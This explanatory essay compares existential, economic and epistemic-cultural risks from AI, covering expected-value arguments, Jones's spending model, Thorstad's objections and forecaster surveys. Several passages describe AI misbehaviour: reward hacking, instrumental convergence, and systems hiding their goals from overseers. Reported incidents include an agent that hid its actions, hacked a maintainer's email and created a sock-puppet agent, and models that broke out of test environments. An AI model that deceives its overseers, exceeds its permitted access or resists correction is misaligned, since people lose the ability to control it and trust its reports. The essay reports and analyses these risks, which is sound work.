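# How to rank the risks of AI: existential, economic, and epistemic and cultural

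## What are the three kinds of risk, and what does it mean to rank them?

People who agree that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous disagree about which danger should come first. Some put human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, above everything else. Others worry most about jobs, wages and the concentration of wealth. Still others focus on shared knowledge, public debate, and the languages, skills and memories that one generation hands to the next. The order matters because a government that gives staff, money and legislative time to one of these risks has less left for the others.

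### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts such outcomes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, reaching technological maturity in an irreparably bad form, and reaching it in good shape but later coming to ruin. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction counts, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. An AI example would be a system that designs its own successors, copies itself onto computers its developers do not run, and takes over so much that nobody can ever correct it or switch it off. Loss of control, meaning a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, is existential only if it is permanent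 and drastically worsens humanity's prospects, so a runaway program that engineers shut down after a week would not qualify.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which recovery is possible. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, several million people die, and then vaccines arrive and societies rebuild. The threshold for "very large" varies by author. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at harm to about a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, requires only several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a still lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a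 Delphi study, which is a survey in several rounds. Its 272 experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things without a price, such as democratic norms. A cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would meet that definition and probably not the other two, so a probability of "AI catastrophe" means little unless the threshold is given with it.

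Economic risk is the risk of harm through AI's effects on jobs, wages, inequality, or the concentration of wealth and economic power. If a bank replaces its call centre with a chatbot, the workers lose their wages, and the bank's shareholders and the company that owns the model share the savings.

Epistemic risk is the risk of harm to a society's ability to form, check and share knowledge and to reason in public. One AI incident that Grey and Segerie mention is a fake video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender. The video temporarily misled anyone who believed it. Such fakes also do wider damage, because people who know they exist have a reason to doubt genuine footage.

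Cultural risk is the loss of variety, skill, language or collective memory in what people make and hand down. Collective memory is what a group keeps and retells about its past. For example, a writing assistant might handle English well and Faroese badly. Faroese speakers who want its help would then write more in English, fewer new Faroese texts would appear, and the next assistant would have even less Faroese to learn from.

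"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how large and lasting a harm is, while "economic", "epistemic" and "cultural" describe what it damages, so the categories overlap. Grey and Segerie give mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic risk, since it could destabilise whole economies. Some writers argue that many smaller harms could add up to an existential one, which is called accumulative existential risk. When people argue about how to rank the three kinds, they are usually comparing extinction and permanent loss of control with economic, epistemic and cultural harms that do not lead to either.

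The same AI system can also pose all three kinds of risk. A general-purpose model can answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer by itself. An insurer might replace its claims staff with it. Programmers might ask it questions in private instead of on a public forum, where others could have read and corrected the answers. Novelists might run their drafts through it, making their prose more alike. A criminal group might use it to attack a country's hospitals and power grid. Its developer, in a hurry, might let it train and check its own successor, until no person can check either model.

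Actual products already cover part of that range. According to the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (14 February 2025), Britain and the AI company Anthropic agreed to explore what AI could do for public services, and Anthropic hoped they would use its assistant Claude. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that by September 2026 Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

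### Four ways of coming first

A risk can rank first in public attention, research funding, legal duties, or the tests developers must run before releasing a model. People arguing about priority often shift from one of these to another.

Polls and headlines show how much attention the public pays to a risk, but poll answers depend a good deal on the question. Quinnipiac University's national survey of 30 September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A Chapman University survey three weeks later found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI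 is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

Funders decide which research gets money, and they may not share the public's worries. In February 2025 the UK government announced that the AI Security Institute, which it funds, would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers also disagree about where the effort should go. Chin cites one work in favor of making catastrophes from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a major research priority, and another in favor of spending the resources on narrower systems rather than hypothetical ones.

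A legal duty is something a legislature or regulator can compel. According to Chin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Unemployment is not on the list, regardless of how many voters worry about it.

Pre-release tests cover even fewer risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has reached consensus on three threats, which Chin lists as those same classes of weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. One reason the list is short is that some harms can't be tested in a laboratory. A developer can check there whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but whether the model will put accountants out of work depends on what thousands of employers do after its release.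 So a harm's absence from the list is weak evidence that developers think it is small.

### What goes into a ranking

Ranking risks starts with their probability and severity. The probability of an event without a track record can't be a measured frequency, so Bostrom uses the term to mean the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. He divides severity into how many people a harm reaches and how badly it affects each of them.

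The simplest way to combine the two is expected value, the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability times its value:

$$E = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

A 1% chance of 100 million deaths and a 50% chance of 2 million deaths both come to an expected one million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks roughly by expected harm and dividing effort in proportion to it. That rule ranks these two risks equally. Many people would still treat them differently, and the remaining quantities help explain why.

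One basis for ranking the risks is reversibility. A laid-off worker may find another job, and a country can repeal a bad law, but nobody can learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe, a point Grey and Segerie give some weight. Cultural losses vary in how reversible they are. A fashion can easily return, but a language with no speakers left hardly ever does.

Estimates also differ in their time horizon. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, while other estimates cover a decade or a century. This difference alone can change the figure, since a steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 5% over five years and about 63% over a hundred.

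Tractability is how much a given effort would reduce a risk, and neglectedness is how little effort the risk already receives. Both affect where additional money or researchers should go, but not which risk is worst. If $10 million would remove a tenth of the expected harm from one risk but only a thousandth from another, the second risk must be a hundred times larger for the money to do as much good there. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find easier gains than those who join later.

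Risks also differ in who bears the harm. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and judged developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues see this gap as an incentive problem. Two risks with the same total harm can also differ in fairness, if one falls on people who gained from the technology and the other on people who did not.

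Governments compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, which is the price they put on a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

At an illustrative price of $10 million per life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths on the same step of their scale as $100 billion in losses, a hundredth of that sum, though they acknowledge that the markers on each step may not be equivalent. This low money threshold means economic risks reach the "catastrophic" step far more easily than they would if lives were valued at $10 million each. It is hard to see how many deaths or dollars would be equivalent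 to a lost language, or to a public that can no longer agree on facts.

### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon resignation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Critics still made the distraction claim, the charge that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

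Early in 2025 official attention turned towards the economic benefits of AI, not its economic risks. At a summit in Paris on 11 February the American vice president, Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He also told the audience that AI would never replace human beings. More than 60 nations, including China, backed a declaration that included a pledge to protect linguistic diversity, but the United States did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and tied the change to economic growth. The institute still listed extreme risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and the technology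 secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change.

The extinction debate intensified again in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but considered it inadequate given the pressure of the race. Coxon also argued that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that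 AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Little of this was new, but it reached far more people than similar resignations had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports about 1 million views for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026; 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024; and more than 100 million for Coxon. Public anger at data centres, which had built up over the year, may explain part of the difference. Another cause may be what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that the warning is true or false.

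*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any equity would have vested, so the accusation fits Coxon badly, although a sincere warning can still be mistaken.

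Politicians of both parties responded. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and that same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The debate continued in November, when the Center for AI Safety led a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, published the day before the company's shares went on sale. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

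Deciding which kind of risk should come first requires examining the arguments for each, how experts and the public compare them, and whether the three are separate at all. It also requires testing the rules for ranking them from this evidence.

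## Why might extinction or permanent loss of control come before everything else?

The case for putting existential risk first usually rests on four premises:

1. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would be a vastly larger loss than any other harm from AI.
2. Nobody could undo it.
3. Its probability is not negligible.
4. People can lower that probability if they try.

These premises don't yet produce a ranking. That takes a rule as well, and advocates usually use expected value. If a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the catastrophe would destroy something worth $L$, then the project is worth

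$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

When $L$ is large enough, even a tiny cut in the probability is worth more than a very successful retraining scheme for laid-off workers.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* turns this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case in the book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes such as asteroids at only about one in 10,000. Ord also complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes.

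The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, even though killing the last 1% adds little to the death toll. Survivors could rebuild over some centuries, whereas extinction would end all art, science and family lines for good. Thorstad (2023) recounts this comparison in *High risk, low reward*, a paper critical of the argument.

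### Counting only people alive today

Even a small risk of extinction means many expected deaths, counting only people alive today. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them comes to 82 million expected deaths, more than eleven times the roughly 7 million people who died of Covid-19. A project that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation.

This sum fits extinction better than loss of control. AI systems might take permanent control but keep humans alive, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares to the way people conserve giant pandas. Few people might die, and much of the loss would fall on later generations who never got to run their own affairs. The case for ranking this outcome first therefore depends more on the interests of people not yet born.

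### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes $10^{16}$ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. A 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of $10^{14}$ future lives, over a million times the expected loss among people alive today.

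Philosophers dispute whether to count the future lives that extinction would prevent. Some hold that failing to create a happy person is not bad. Others give less weight to the well-being of future people, or think that duties to people alive now, such as making up for past injustices, take precedence.

The number is also doubtful. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's figure describes how many people the Earth could hold, while demographers ask how many are likely to be born. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. One projection puts all future births at no more than 20 to 30 billion if the worldwide rate settles at about 1.66 children per woman. Adding 30 billion future people would raise the expected toll of a 1% risk from 82 million to about 380 million, a large increase but far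 short of a millionfold one. Projections over several centuries could easily be wrong, and they leave out any digital minds.

Even people who accept the larger numbers may not want governments to act on them. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the appeal to the far future is too demanding, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. A democratic government can't adopt that as policy, and they think it doesn't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

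### What would removing the risk be worth in money?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies that kind of analysis to AI. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes that this exceeds US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. But the $100,000 is the value of protecting all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, while GDP is a yearly amount. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the sum works out at 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

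To make that allowance, Jones derives a condition for the best share of GDP to spend, $s$:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}$$

Here $\delta$ is the extinction risk, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. $\tilde{V}$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

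The full model lets $\eta$ vary with the amount spent. In its baseline, a single 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

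| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, far above what anyone spends now.

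In a third of the runs, however, the best budget was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it, for example if the risk were 0.1% or if spending were five times less effective than in the baseline. Jones assumes the effectiveness figures rather than estimating them from data, so the model shows how much spending is worthwhile on the assumption that it can lower the risk.

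The model also weighs safety spending against ordinary consumption. It leaves out spending to protect jobs or public knowledge, so it supports a large budget for preventing extinction without showing that this should come before those aims. It also assumes that AI will be developed anyway. In an earlier paper, Jones asked whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for much faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary death rates. Valuing life highly can therefore be a reason to build a dangerous technology as well as a reason not to.

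### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

If a big enough reward can make up for any odds, people can put almost any cause first by describing a big enough reward. Pascal's Wager uses this reasoning to justify believing in God, since even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs whatever one gives up by believing. The usual reply is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) makes the same point about the far future by imagining a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas music forever. Nobody should plan around this possibility, even though the stakes would be enormous.

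Some defenders of the argument rely on very long odds. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate of $10^{52}$ future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. That leaves $10^{48}$ expected people, so lowering extinction risk by one part in $10^{20}$ would still create $10^{28}$ expected lives. At those odds, almost any project could qualify as a priority.

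One defence against such reasoning is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in $10^{16}$. A 1% risk of extinction is well above all of these. But a funder is paying for the probability that a particular effort prevents the catastrophe, which is much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe itself.

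The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That probability is at Condorcet's threshold and ten times Borel's. They point out that cyclists sensibly wear a helmet on a 35-mile ride, even though the risk of dying is about 1 in a million.

Their figure also allows a rough comparison with other good causes. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth 82,000 lives, at about $12,000 each. A government that values a life at $10 million should gladly pay that. A donor might not, because the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Since 1 in 100,000 is meant as a lower bound, the true figure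 could be high enough to reverse the donor's choice, but nobody knows it well.

### What if later centuries are just as dangerous?

Thorstad's main objection accepts expected value and asks how long humanity would last if it got through this century. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human life the same value $v$ and the same extinction risk $r$. The expected value of the future is then

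$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risks unchanged, the gain is exactly $fv$, where $v$ is the value of one century, regardless of the risk per century $r$. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

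The objection is to the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else. A century of life for billions of people is still a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today and that the objection does little to weaken the case for them. The 82 million expected deaths and Jones's model are therefore largely unaffected.

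That claim can hold if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.1%, the gain falls to 16 centuries, and if the dangerous period also lasts 20 centuries, it falls to less than half a century. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

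Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or settling other planets would end the dangerous period soon enough. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would have little trouble defeating a few colonists on Mars. But in a footnote he sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could bring safety. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses it. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, whereas superintelligence may be dangerous mainly while people are first building it. If they get through that transition, a well-behaved system might also suppress other threats.

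The same essay objects to assuming a single fixed risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37%, so someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes a long future much more likely than the higher estimate alone implies.

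The risk also doesn't have to fall suddenly. A commenter on Chappell (2025), *Rule high stakes in, not out*, worked out that a gradual decline would be enough to make a vast future possible, and retracted an earlier claim that it would require implausibly tiny risks later on. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, and 20% divided by n in the nth century. Humanity would then have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance would be effectively zero.

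*Three mistakes* makes two further corrections to the usual calculations:

- **Cumulative risk.** Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds small because it refers to the whole billion years. To have even that chance of lasting so long, humanity would need to keep extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many advocates estimate for this century.
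- **Background risk.** Preventing one kind of catastrophe saves only the future that other catastrophes would have spared. Thorstad reworks a study of a $250 billion programme against biological threats, one of whose models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and benefits limited to this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

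Chappell replies that these models don't settle the matter even if they are probably right. If there is a 99% chance that the stakes are modest and a 1% chance that they are astronomical, the 1% chance accounts for most of the expected value, unless some equally likely scenario has astronomical stakes in the opposite direction. The arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad answers that the 1% figure needs evidence. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is very high now, that it will soon drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Each further doubt, whether about population size or ethics, reduces the expected value by further orders of magnitude. In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell objects that it is unfair to treat one side's starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument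 only from the other.

Neither side can measure the probability they disagree about. The idea that AI could end the dangerous period is at least a specific reason to put that probability above zero. But as a commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post observes, an argument for reducing the risks of technology now also depends on someone building a technology powerful enough to remove the risks from all the others. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept that argument.

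### Where should the next unit of effort go?

Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that reducing the risk of extinction should override everything else because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

A 1% chance of extinction takes only 1% off the expected value of a language archive, even though the archive would be useless after extinction. Krueger thinks extinction could be more likely than not, in which case the archive would lose more than half its expected value. Even then, the best use of another dollar or researcher depends on how tractable each risk is. People fit smoke alarms to protect their homes from fire, but still spend most of their money on other things. In Jones's baseline, spending to reduce the risk also stops at 15.8%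 of GDP, with a 0.67% risk of extinction remaining, because beyond that point people gain more from spending the money on themselves.

Putting survival first can also go wrong for people who care most about the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world where terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is therefore 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, humanity should still choose the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the government fell after a century and diversity recovered, accepting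 it could easily be the better choice.

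## How likely is such a catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction. Published estimates range from almost zero to 99%, partly because they refer to different events over different periods. Most concern either AI systems taking power while pursuing goals nobody intended, or people using AI to kill on a vast scale.

### AI systems that seek power

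Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. The score only approximates what people want, so the model may learn to earn it in ways they would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and no risk of being shut down. A system with an unintended goal therefore has a reason to seek money and computing power and to resist being shut down or corrected, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If the system could hide its goal from its overseers until companies and governments depended on it, the overseers might find out too late to stop it.

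Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, put a number on each step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
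| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Small changes in them have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives less than 2%. Someone who thinks progress since 2022 has made the first two steps certain would get about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

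There is now evidence for the middle of this chain. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, described the case in a lecture reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems.

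People discovered these incidents, and none led to a lasting loss of control. The agent in the British test was also pursuing a task people had given it, though by means they had not approved. It is still conjecture that a system would keep a goal of its own across many tasks, coordinate with copies of itself for months, and win against governments trying to shut it down. Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research by itself as low, though with less confidence than before.

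### People who use AI for mass harm

Here the harmful goal comes from a person. Someone who wants to kill many people gets a model to supply expertise they lack or to do the work for them. They then have to make the weapon, spread it and get past any defences.

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Christiano has since said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Weak security at the developers matters here because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

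Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons is about the knowledge that models can provide. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Nobody is known to have caused mass deaths with a weapon that AI helped to design. Lack of knowledge is also not the only obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained chemists, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. To cause extinction, a pathogen would also have to reach almost every isolated community.

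### What forecasters and researchers expect

The most careful comparison of experts with good forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its design. About 170 people took part, half of them specialists in the risks and half "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. They answered 59 questions alone, then debated them, first with specialists and superforecasters in separate groups and then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went.

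The tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), found that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The gap was proportionally widest for extinction by engineered pathogens, at 0.01% against 1%. The two groups barely moved closer after months of debate, even though participants could earn money for good arguments.

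A good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. According to a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. Both groups expected it too late, which is a reason to be wary of the lowest extinction figures.

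Surveys of AI researchers give somewhat higher numbers. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since the second question covers only some of the same outcomes. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording was enough to double the median.

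In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the reasons behind these answers ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. The responses fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. These last two opinions are compatible, and some people must have held both, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

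Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew the field tended to worry more. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

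Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the survey supports this only weakly. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, one would expect the reading to change opinions more, although five minutes is not long. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

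### What prominent researchers think now

Several well-known researchers have given much higher figures in 2026. Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks as a private citizen. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense doesn't require extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

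Other estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave one in an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised in StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). The table lists it with the others.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% |
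| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | To 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 100 years | 5% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | To 2040 | 35–40% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if development continues at full speed | 3 years | About 50% |

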